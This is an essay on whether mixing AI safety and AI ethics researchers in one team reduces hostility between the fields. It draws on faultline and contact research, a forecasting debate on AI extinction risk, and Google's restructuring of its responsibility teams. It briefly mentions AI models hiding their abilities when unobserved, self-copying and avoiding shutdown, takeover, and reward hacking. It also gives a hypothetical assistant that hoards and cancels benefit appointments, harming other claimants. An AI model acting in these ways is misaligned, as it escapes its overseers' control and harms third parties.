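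A demographic faultline can exist without splitting a team. *Subgroup Splits in Diverse Work Teams* found that members' identification with their team and their emotional exhaustion depended on whether they perceived subgroups, not on the faultline itself. A manager could therefore learn more by asking members whether they see subgroups than by studying their ages and degrees.

Opinions can also come to follow a faultline they were unrelated to at first. *Why do faultlines matter* (2007) describes a computer simulation in which team members like and imitate people who resemble them, and dislike and move away from people who don't. Strong faultlines weakened the simulated teams even when opinions were at first unrelated to demographic characteristics. A simulation can show only that this is possible, but it suggests that a mixed AI team could start with varied opinions about extinction risk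 in both fields and end up with one opinion per field, without anyone learning anything new about AI.

### When a team uses its differences

Research on diverse teams had long given contradictory results. *A question of time* summarises it as showing that diversity may lead to better decisions but is also linked to less liking among members, less communication between subgroups and more conflict. One popular explanation was that differences in knowledge help while differences in age, gender or ethnicity do harm. The psychologists Daan van Knippenberg, Carsten De Dreu and Astrid Homan rejected this explanation in 2004. In their categorisation-elaboration model, any kind of difference can help or harm a team.

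The good effects come from elaboration, in which members share what they know, think about what others have told them and work out together what it implies for the task. Elaboration is worthwhile only if the task is complicated enough to need it, and it happens only if members are motivated and able to do it. An ethics researcher adds little to a mixed AI team that is running a standard benchmark. But if the team has to decide which errors in a benefits system are serious, her knowledge of what happens to rejected claimants could change the whole test.

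The bad effects start with categorisation, in which members see each other as "us" and "them". In the model, categorisation turns into bias only when people feel that the other group threatens their own group's value or distinctiveness, and bias then stops them from using what the other group knows. Suppose the safety researchers on a team hear that the company will fund only one of the two fields next year. If an ethics researcher then correctly points out that the safety researchers' test cases are unrealistic, they may take this as an attack on their budget and ignore it.

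The model therefore gives a company a reason to care about hostility even if it wants only good research. It also explains how Hewstone and Brown's advice to keep professions visible could work in one team and fail in another. Professional labels help elaboration by reminding people that a colleague knows something they don't, but they also make it easier to take criticism as a threat.

In a 2007 experiment, Homan, van Knippenberg and two colleagues persuaded some groups with a faultline that diversity improves performance and others that similarity does. The groups that believed in diversity performed better when members held different information, because they discussed and combined it more thoroughly, but the belief made no difference when everyone had the same information. These were temporary groups working on a single task, and being told that diversity helps would presumably do less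 for researchers who have already read each other's attacks.

### A team of twelve

Suppose a company chooses six safety researchers and six ethics researchers to evaluate the model that advises officials on benefit claims. Half of the twelve are senior and half are junior. Half think AI poses a serious risk of human extinction, and half doubt it. Two very different teams could fit this description.

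| | Senior, worried | Senior, doubtful | Junior, worried | Junior, doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned team: safety researchers | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aligned team: ethics researchers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Crossed team: safety researchers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Crossed team: ethics researchers | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each team contains 36 possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. In the aligned team, no pair shares the same seniority or the same view of extinction risk. In the crossed team, 28 of the 36 pairs share at least one of these.

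Suppose the team has money left for either more automated tests of whether the model behaves differently when nobody is checking, or more interviews with claimants. In the aligned team, the safety researchers will probably favour the tests, since they know how to run them and worry about models that hide what they can do. The ethics researchers will probably favour the interviews. The senior people are all on one side, so if the team chooses the tests, the ethics researchers can't tell whether they lost the argument or were outranked. The next disagreement will probably split the team into the same two groups of six. A junior ethics researcher who has noticed that claimants misunderstand one of the test questions may decide it isn't worth mentioning.

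The crossed team may argue just as much, but the sides will change more often. Three of the safety researchers doubt the extinction risk and may think the team has enough tests for hidden behaviour, while three of the ethics researchers worry about that risk and may want more tests. If they argue about rank, each field has three senior members to speak for it. People can't guess a colleague's opinion from her field, so they have to ask her.

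Faultline research favours the crossed team, but its members may seem less typical of their fields. Safety researchers may see an ethics colleague who worries about extinction as an exception and go on thinking that other ethics researchers are unreasonable. The aligned team has more typical members, but a safety researcher who spends a year arguing with its ethics researchers may end up with a worse opinion of their whole field.

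Crossing seniority avoids this problem, because a senior ethics researcher is no less typical of her field than a junior one. The same is probably true of gender, employer and office location. A manager could cross all of these and still have team members whose views on extinction are typical of their fields. The main obstacle would be the cost to the company of paying senior people from both fields.

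## Sceptics and worried experts debating AI risk for eight weeks

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people with opposed views to debate the risk of human extinction from AI for eight weeks. By the end, most could explain the other side's main arguments, but those arguments had persuaded very few of them.

The institute called the project an adversarial collaboration. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues use the term for projects in which "opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests". Nobody can yet test whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100, so the participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in December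 2025. The organisers wanted to know why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI, not whether contact would make them like each other, but the project is the closest thing to an experiment in which safety researchers spent weeks talking to people who doubt their central claim.

### Who took part and what they did

Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about political events no more than two years away. The other two were experts in a relevant field. All eleven had taken part in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, where they put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%.

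The other eleven, whom the institute called "concerned", were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them, and the institute found the rest through a wider search. It looked for cooperative people on both sides, which presumably kept out many of the most combative.

The institute asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading and extra sessions with AI risk experts, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

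Most of the discussion took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-hour video call with someone from the other side. The pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions that might explain why they disagreed. A moderator usually steered the call, and moderators stepped in a few times when forum threads became combative. The four calls added up to only about four hours, so most of the 31 or 80 hours went on reading, writing and forecasting.

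The participants were looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. They and the staff came up with about 250 ideas, and the staff turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their estimate of the risk would be if it happened.

The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, widening the gap to about 30 percentage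 points. If METR didn't find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Both thought the second outcome more likely, so on average the answer would narrow their gap by only about one point.

Part of the difficulty was that the two sides wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about whether researchers were learning to make AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Answering one side's questions would often not have changed the other side's views.

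These conditional forecasts were also unreliable. Concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37% for catastrophe when they spent ten minutes on what they would think if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a similar question.

### What happened to the estimates

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years.

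| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

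At the end of the project, the concerned experts' median estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics'. The sceptics' median had risen slightly, but their mean had fallen from 0.54% to 0.46%. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another only corrected a typing error.

The concerned group moved more consistently, with six of the eleven lowering their estimates and none raising them. But three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and regulators had begun to respond. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had decided that some of the futures they feared were AI takeovers that would not count as existential catastrophes, and the sixth gave no reason. The discussions may have helped change a few of these estimates, but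 no comparison group made forecasts for eight weeks without talking to the other side, so the size of their effect is unknown.

The three who cited policy did so even though concerned participants had often predicted that new policies would make little difference to their estimates. If people are this bad at predicting what will change their minds, a mixed team shouldn't rely too heavily on its members' promises to reconsider after a particular test result.

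In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, one of the study's authors, says he sees no evidence that participants would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours on the project instead of 50 to 100. However, nobody has tried a project that long. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the organisers ask whether longer projects or meetings in person would work better.

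The estimates are now old. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. The study's 22 participants might give very different answers today, so the study is much better evidence about how people respond to their opponents' arguments than about what either side now believes.

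### Good summaries and little trust

In a survey at the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly reported that the other side thought AI was improving fast, that controlling it was technically difficult, and that competition would make companies careless.

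Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups understood each other's arguments well. This is probably right about the main points, but the organisers themselves judged how well the summaries matched the arguments, and the summaries have gaps. A commenter on the institute's post noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The omission seems small because the survey quotes only one concerned participant making this point, but Rosenberg and colleagues treat it as one of the deepest differences between the groups. The sceptics assumed that humanity would survive and asked what could go wrong, while the concerned participants started from the opposite assumption.

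One of the recorded calls shows how hard this difference was to discuss. Blake thought the world was too complicated for theories about AI to predict it well, and put the risk at about one in a thousand. But Blake doubted that current safeguards were sufficient or that better ones would arrive in time. Wesley, from the concerned group, couldn't see how these views fitted together. "Why does the complexity save you?" Wesley asked, since outcomes nobody had predicted could also be bad. They ran out of time while the moderator was still confused. Blake still enjoyed the call and said it gave "a better sense of where Wesley is coming from".

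Participants trusted their own side's judgement much more than the other's. For the median sceptic, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their views on AI risk. For the concerned group, one of the most informative questions was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said the researchers' change of view would make no difference to them. "They seem to think very differently to me," one explained.

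This lack of trust helps explain why the estimates barely changed. If someone considers eleven opponents as reliable as herself, their disagreement is evidence that she may be wrong, which gives her a reason to move towards them even if she has heard no new argument. But she can understand their arguments fully and still keep her estimate if she thinks their reasoning is flawed.

Rosenberg and colleagues report no measure of liking or respect taken before the project, so they can't show whether either changed. At the end, they asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied or very satisfied and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three dissatisfied. Nobody asked participants what they thought of the other group's whole field, and they could have a low opinion of it even if they were satisfied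 with their debating partners. The study therefore provides very little evidence about dislike, although it does provide evidence about disagreement.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about longer periods and less extreme disasters, and the groups' answers were closer. Both groups expected very capable AI by 2100 and gave fairly similar chances of at least one very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a large drop in human well-being.

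The concerned participants put most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The median answer for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

The 30% and 40% estimates overstate how closely the two groups agreed. At least three-quarters of the concerned participants thought a bad outcome more likely than the median sceptic did. The list of outcomes was also so broad that two people could give the same probability while imagining different disasters.

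Some participants may have agreed more about policy than about probability. Blake thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high", and a moderator strongly agreed. Two researchers who think like this could recommend the same safety test even if their estimates differed. But they would still have trouble dividing a budget, because someone who expects the danger in four centuries can reasonably want to spend more of this year's money on people AI systems are harming now.

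### Allport's conditions and the absence of ethics researchers

The project had clear support from authority, since the institute organised it, paid participants for their time and provided moderators. It met contact theory's other conditions less fully.

Participants had equal status in most of the formal arrangements. They answered the same forecasting questions and had to summarise each other's views during calls. But the organisers also asked the sceptics to read a series of essays making the concerned group's case, and arranged three question sessions for them with AI risk experts. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent readings or sessions for the concerned group. This was a reasonable way to test whether the sceptics simply hadn't heard the best arguments, but it treated them more like students than the concerned group. A mixed team would make the same mistake if it required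 its ethics researchers to read the safety literature without assigning its safety researchers any reading from ethics.

The participants shared the goal of finding good cruxes, and the calls required some cooperation. But they each submitted their own forecasts and could do most of the work alone, so in this respect they were more like the men in the bakery's mixing rooms than those on its conveyor belts. A project in which both sides had to sign one set of conclusions would have been a stronger test of contact.

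The results are hard to apply to mixed safety and ethics teams mainly because the sceptics were mostly generalist forecasters. They doubted that AI would cause extinction this century because the world usually changes slowly, people are hard to wipe out, and long theoretical arguments about the future often fail. An ethics researcher may share these doubts, but many ethics researchers also argue that attention to extinction risk distracts from AI's present harms, and no forecast about 2100 can settle that argument.

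The two sides also had less to quarrel about than safety and ethics researchers do. Nothing suggests that the superforecasters were competing with the safety researchers for grants or jobs, and several of them said they were worried about AI. One said that sceptics saw even a 1% risk as high. If eight weeks of polite, paid discussion changed few minds in this group, I would expect similar discussion to change fewer in a group that began with open resentment.

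### Scientists who worked with their opponents

In other adversarial collaborations, opponents usually collect new data together, so they have more to go on than each other's arguments. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but do become a little more open-minded.

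None of the 29 said the results had favoured their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough. This could partly be bias, but the results were also often mixed. For example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025), subtitled "The Answer Depends on the Question", covers two preregistered studies with 6,181 Americans. The opponents disagreed about whether people on the political right, people at both extremes, or neither are especially slow to change their beliefs in response to evidence.

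Working relations were much better than one might expect. When asked about conflict, respondents most often said there had been none. Of the 29 respondents, 27 would do another adversarial collaboration, though nine of them only under particular circumstances. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the result was better. As in de Jong's conversations between British voters, people could get along while still disagreeing.

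These figures almost certainly overstate how well the method works. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied had finished a project or nearly finished one, so people who quarrelled and gave up are missing. Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote both this survey and the forecasting study, is a long-standing supporter of adversarial collaboration. Nobody asked the scholars whether their opinion of the opposing camp as a whole had improved.

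Neutral arbiters also helped keep the peace by pausing meetings when people got angry and sometimes negotiating with each side in separate email threads. Participants recommended having an arbiter whom both sides trust, choosing opponents who are willing to learn, and writing down in advance what each side predicts. A mixed AI team could easily adopt all of this, but choosing only the most open-minded opponents would repeat the problem of the Birmingham course, whose students didn't see their classmates as typical of their groups.

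Opponents can also reach agreement too easily, by choosing a test that matters to neither of them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from an adversarial collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness, warns that researchers looking for an experiment about which every theory makes a prediction may have to settle for one that concerns only a minor part of each theory. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher evaluating the model that advises officials on benefit claims could do the same by agreeing to measure its average accuracy. Both would accept the measure as fair, but the result wouldn't settle either researcher's main question.

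## Safety and ethics research inside Google

Google has employed both safety and ethics researchers for years, sometimes in the same unit and sometimes in different ones. Each reorganisation changed who was likely to meet whom, as the asbestos removal did on the Jussieu campus. But Google's managers chose which teams to move for their own reasons, so these moves are a much worse experiment than those at Jussieu. No public survey records what the two groups think of each other.

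The available evidence concerns how the company treated the groups and what their members wrote together. It bears mainly on two of Allport's conditions, cooperation and support from authorities.

### Separate groups before 2023

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had both AI safety and AI ethics researchers early on. *We want AI to benefit the world*, an old page from the laboratory's website, describes its safety teams and a group called Ethics & Society. The safety teams worked on specification (defining what a system should do), robustness (making sure it still works in unfamiliar or hostile conditions) and assurance (checking and controlling it while it runs). Ethics & Society consisted of ethicists and policy researchers, who held public discussions and citizens' juries with partners such as the Royal Society. DeepMind said the group worked closely with its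 AI researchers, but companies tend to describe their own teamwork generously, so this is weak evidence of how often the safety and ethics researchers met.

Google's research division was separate from DeepMind. It included Google Brain and the Ethical AI group, which Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, three of whom worked at Google Brain in 2016. An Ethical AI researcher who wanted to talk to DeepMind's safety teams had to contact a different organisation, usually in another country.

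### The departures of Gebru and Mitchell

Gebru, Mitchell and others wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, which the pause letter later cited. In late 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google employees off it. Gebru replied with a list of conditions and wrote that if Google didn't meet them, she would work out a date to leave. Google treated this as a resignation and ended her employment at once.

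Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant research and that Gebru had decided to resign. By February 2021 the company was referring to her "exit", according to *Google overhauls ethical AI team*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The two sides agree on most of the events but disagree about whether Gebru's offer to leave later counted as an immediate resignation, and whether Google was right to stop the paper.

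Members of Ethical AI demanded that Google reinstate Gebru, and more than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of solidarity. In February Google put the engineer Marian Croak in charge of a new centre that would oversee Ethical AI and coordinate research on fairness and bias across ten teams. A day after announcing the centre, Google dismissed Mitchell. The company had been investigating her and accused her of copying confidential files. Press reports at the time said she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, which is compatible with the company's accusation.

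The affair tests whether managers will back ethics researchers whose findings embarrass the company, which is a more basic kind of support than Allport had in mind. If managers won't, equal status on a mixed team means little, because the ethics researchers can lose their jobs for doing their work well. Google was not deciding anything about contact with safety researchers, and nothing suggests that safety researchers had a part in either departure.

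Pettigrew's list treats the support of authorities, law and custom as one condition, but at Google thousands of colleagues supported Gebru while her managers did not. Google could fairly reply that it had not abandoned the field, since Croak's centre had a wider reach than Ethical AI, but an employer can spend more on ethics research and still get rid of its best-known critics.

The departures probably also changed which ethics researchers were left to work with safety researchers. Gebru later founded the DAIR Institute, which published the statement against the pause letter. People who thought Google had treated her unjustly had a reason to leave or not to apply, so those who stayed may be easier for safety colleagues to get on with. But safety colleagues may then see them as exceptions among ethics researchers, as happened on the Birmingham course. Ethics researchers elsewhere may also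 dismiss Google's ethicists for having accepted how the company behaved.

### The 2023 merger and later moves

In April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, describe the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. The ethics researchers in Google's research division did not join the new unit. In *Google DeepMind*, the memo announcing the merger, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis list responsible AI among the subjects that would stay in Google Research under the executive James Manyika. DeepMind kept its own ethicists, so the merger brought together the people who build models but left the company's ethics researchers in two places.

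A year later Google reversed this. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told staff that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would move into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to the central Trust and Safety department.

| Date | Safety teams | Ethics and responsibility teams |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2023 | Mostly DeepMind | DeepMind and Google Research |
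| After April 2023 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind and Google Research |
| After April 2024 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, and Trust and Safety |
| Plan for September 2026 | Google DeepMind | A unit of about 90 people moves from Google DeepMind to global affairs |

The 2024 memo seems to support ethics research strongly, because access to a model before its release lets researchers influence it. Pichai also ended the memo by reminding employees that Google "is a business" and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics", though he wanted to preserve open discussion. An ethics researcher who objects to selling a model to a police force might well be told that this is politics, which is unlikely to happen to a safety researcher who reports that the model hides its abilities.

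In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations and reports to Pichai, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility unit into global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the reorganisation to early September.

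The unit being moved out of DeepMind does both safety and ethics work, although the plan looks like an attempt to separate the two. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026), a summary of the *Journal*'s report, says the unit tests whether Google's models could help someone cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. DIGITIMES calls it a safety team in the headline and a responsibility team in the article. Safety teams that work on model behaviour, privacy and security would stay in DeepMind, according to Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, which is an unsigned summary and not a strong source. If it is right, the people who test for weapons risks will stay with the people who study users, and both will move away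 from the more technical safety researchers.

Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the teams building Gemini, Google's main AI model, were doing. Some asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear that the unit will become worse at detecting threats. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would give them more influence over safety across its models and products.

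The complaint about independence is less straightforward than the one about access. A team that tests DeepMind's models isn't independent while it reports to DeepMind's managers, so leaving could make it easier to deliver bad news. But the people it would join have to persuade governments that Google's models are safe, which gives them a reason to dislike a finding that one of them isn't.

Global affairs also has a discouraging history with this kind of work. It housed Responsible Innovation, a small team that was Google's main internal watchdog on AI ethics. In January 2024 the team lost its leader and Google began restructuring it, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but wouldn't give details.

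Google defended the 2024 move by arguing that responsibility researchers should be near the people who build models, and the 2026 move by arguing that they should be near each other. Both arguments are reasonable, but moving the researchers so often is harder to defend. The 2024 arrangement was due to last about 29 months, and at Jussieu joint papers didn't increase until at least two years after laboratories became neighbours. If Google's researchers needed as long, the benefits would have started only shortly before the company planned to separate many of them.

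Some of the conflict at Google in 2026 cut across the two fields. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes its author's campaigns to stop the company from selling cloud services to agencies within the US Department of Homeland Security, and then to keep it from signing a military AI deal without limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The author "wanted AI ethics commitments to hold under pressure", but published the account on the Effective Altruism Forum, which has closer ties to AI safety. Opposing a contract like this could give researchers from both fields a common goal, but their employer may not share it, so they might have to cooperate without its support.

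### The AI assistants report

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) is the largest piece of joint writing from these years. It is about AI systems that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, such as arranging a trip or managing correspondence. Of its 57 authors, 35 worked at Google DeepMind, 16 at Google Research and one at Jigsaw, another Google unit. The other five came from outside the company.

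The author list doesn't separate safety from ethics researchers, and their other work is only a rough guide. Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton clearly belong to safety. Krakovna is known for collecting examples of reward hacking, and she co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Laura Weidinger, William Isaac and the Edinburgh philosopher Shannon Vallor clearly belong to ethics. About a year after the letter, Krakovna co-wrote the report with several researchers from the field whose members had attacked the letter most sharply. Many of the other authors fit neither label. Iason Gabriel, the first author, is a philosopher best known for writing about value alignment, which researchers in both fields consider their subject.

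The text has 20 chapters. An introduction and three chapters on the technology come first, followed by four on value alignment, well-being, safety and malicious uses, five on the relationship between an assistant and its user, six on society, and a conclusion. The safety chapter takes up 13 of the 211 pages before the bibliography, and the chapter on access and opportunity takes up 11. Each chapter has its own list of authors. Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling wrote the executive summary and the introduction.

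Safety researchers often treat alignment as getting a system to do what someone intends, and ethics researchers ask whose intentions count. Gabriel and colleagues combine these concerns by arguing that an aligned assistant must respond appropriately to the competing claims of users, developers and society. Suppose a woman tells her assistant to get her the earliest possible appointment at a benefits office, and it reserves ten slots and cancels nine of them the night before. A safety researcher would see an accident caused by a badly specified instruction, while an ethics researcher would see that claimants without an assistant now wait longer. Under this definition, both are describing a failure of alignment, and the assistant could be misaligned even if the woman was happy with it.

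The division into chapters works against this. According to the introduction, each question is covered in detail in its own chapter, although understanding one set of issues often helps with another. Someone writing about safety could finish without waiting for whoever was writing about the environment, so most authors were more like the workers in the bakery's mixing rooms than those on its conveyor belts. The lead authors, who had to make 20 chapters fit together, presumably depended on their colleagues far more than most of the other 54 did. If the bakery results carry over, the lead authors' opinions of the other field were also the most likely to change. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's terms, the opening is critical bridging, while the chapter plan is closer to coexistence.

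Ethics researchers led the project and chose its framework, so safety researchers contributed to a book with "ethics" in the title. In Fisher's placements, by contrast, the visiting social scientist adopted the laboratory's goals. The last author, Manyika, oversaw Google Research, which suggests that senior management supported the project. His involvement may also have made some authors careful about criticising Google.

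The report appeared in the same month that Google announced the transfer of its responsible AI teams to DeepMind, so its Google Research and DeepMind authors must have done most of the work while they were still in separate units. Evidently, people who wanted to collaborate could do so without sharing a unit.

The report is limited as evidence about contact because nobody assigned its authors at random, and researchers who already respected each other were presumably more likely to agree to take part. Good relations may have led to the report, and working on it may not have improved them. Counting co-authors would also overstate the amount of contact, because 57 authors make 1,596 pairs, many of which may never have spoken.

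### Evaluating more than the model

A smaller group, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), had already tried to widen what counts as a safety test. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, they proposed evaluating a system in three layers. The first is capability, what the model can do when tested alone. Most safety evaluation takes place at this layer. The second is human interaction, what happens when people use the system. The third is systemic impact, the system's effect on the institutions and society around it.

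For the model that advises officials on benefit claims, a capability test would measure how often it misstates the rules. A test of human interaction would measure whether officials notice the mistakes or follow the advice anyway. To study systemic impact, researchers would check whether some groups of claimants had stopped receiving money they were entitled to. The model could do well on the capability test and badly on the others, for example if its rare mistakes were all about disabled claimants and officials had stopped checking its advice.

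Weidinger and colleagues base this on system safety, an engineering tradition in which the context of use determines whether a component is dangerous. Their choice of language probably helps, because an ethics researcher who proposes two more layers of testing is offering to improve the safety team's existing work, while one who says the team's tests ignore society may sound like a critic. A shared name can still favour one group, as Kauff and colleagues warned, but Weidinger and colleagues also redefined "safety evaluation" to include work such as a study of claimants.

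It is less clear whether safety researchers helped to write the paper. All 13 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and 11 of them later contributed to the AI assistants report, but neither Krakovna nor Kenton was among them. Most of the authors whose field is easy to identify come from ethics. The paper is therefore better evidence that ethics researchers can build on safety research than that the two groups worked together. The same idea reappears in the assistants report, which calls for studies of human interaction and social effects because tests of the model alone miss too much.

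By 2026 Google's responsibility unit was working in at least the first two layers, since it tested models for dangerous knowledge and studied how chatbots affect their users. There is no public evidence on whether the 2023 paper influenced this work. Both kinds of study are most useful before a model's release, while the developers can still change it. If the staff are right that moving to global affairs will let them see less of Gemini, they will learn about new capabilities later, and the safety researchers who stay in DeepMind will have fewer people nearby who know how users respond to those capabilities.

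## The contact conditions applied to a mixed safety and ethics team

A manager planning a mixed safety and ethics team has to reason from other cases. The table lists which of Allport's conditions each case met, based on what people did rather than what the organisers intended.

| Case | Conditions in place | What changed | What did not change, or nobody measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football league in Iraq | All four | Christians kept training with Muslim players | Trust in Muslim strangers |
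| Bakery, conveyor belts | Equal pay, a shared product, management support, constant coordination | Hindus became more comfortable with Muslim colleagues; output fell, then recovered | Attitudes outside work (not measured) |
| Bakery, mixing rooms | The same, but with little coordination | Teammates blamed each other more | Output and attitudes |
| Bristol courses | All four, for two and a half days at most | Students rated the other profession more highly | Later attitudes (not measured) |
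| Birmingham course | Support from authorities, but little joint work | Students used new methods of care | Ratings of the other professions |
| SynBERC under Rabinow | Support from the funder, at first | Relations got worse | Biologists' attitudes (not measured) |
| Jussieu moves | A shared building | New neighbours wrote more papers together after two years | Attitudes (not measured) |
| Harvard evenings | A chance to win the same grants | People in the same clinical area applied together more often | Applications across clinical areas |
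| AI risk debate | Support from the organisers, partly equal status | Participants could summarise their opponents' arguments | Most of the gap in risk estimates |
| Google's AI assistants report | Management support, a shared product | 57 people wrote a long report together | Attitudes (not measured) |

The judgements below rely mainly on comparisons within a single experiment, such as between conveyor belts and mixing rooms, or between the Mexican pairs who met as equals and those who didn't. Counting the conditions in each row would be misleading because the cases differ in too many other ways.

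### Equal status

Of the contact conditions, equal status is the one a mixed team is most likely to lack, but not because there are few ethics researchers. In the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller collected, 1,233 repeat authors wrote only about safety and 1,003 only about ethics. The collection has 2,874 purely safety papers and 2,959 purely ethics papers. It leaves out preprints, which matter more in safety, so the true numbers may be less even. The ratio inside AI companies could also be very different.

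Funding is harder to compare, because nobody appears to have added up both fields' money in the same way. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists employees of the leading AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation and two wealthy individual donors among safety's funders. Chen suspects that the donors' fortunes also depend heavily on AI. This could cause trouble in a mixed team even if nobody envied the money. An ethics researcher who blames AI companies for much of the harm she studies may wonder how freely a colleague can criticise them when his grant depends on their share price.

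In the survey by Bo and colleagues, technical and sociotechnical researchers reported almost the same difficulty funding studies with human participants (2.1 and 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 4). This complicates the view that one field is well funded and the other is not. But sociotechnical researchers do more of these studies, so the shortage probably affects more of their work.

The same survey provides the best evidence on whose methods people respect. Respondents rated how useful different methods would be for studying four risks. For biased decisions, a serious risk that already exists, sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people about 0.74 points higher than methods such as automated benchmarks. This preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers and 0.33 points weaker for future risks. Adding these estimates gives the preferences below.

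| Preference for methods involving people | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | +0.74 | +0.42 |
| Human extinction | +0.41 | +0.09 |

On these figures, technical researchers think studies of people are more useful than benchmarks for the risk of biased decisions and about equally useful for the risk of extinction, so they don't look down on such studies. The figures rest on the assumption that the difference between the two groups is the same for every risk, and they come mostly from people who attended a joint conference, so they may be too favorable. Technical researchers were also much more likely to say that uncertainty about the methods had held them back (1.9 against 0.87). A joint project could reduce this lack of familiarity.

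Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", where researchers include a few human participants to make a study look valid. A mixed team has the same problem when its ethics researcher's interviews appear in the final report but never affect the test.

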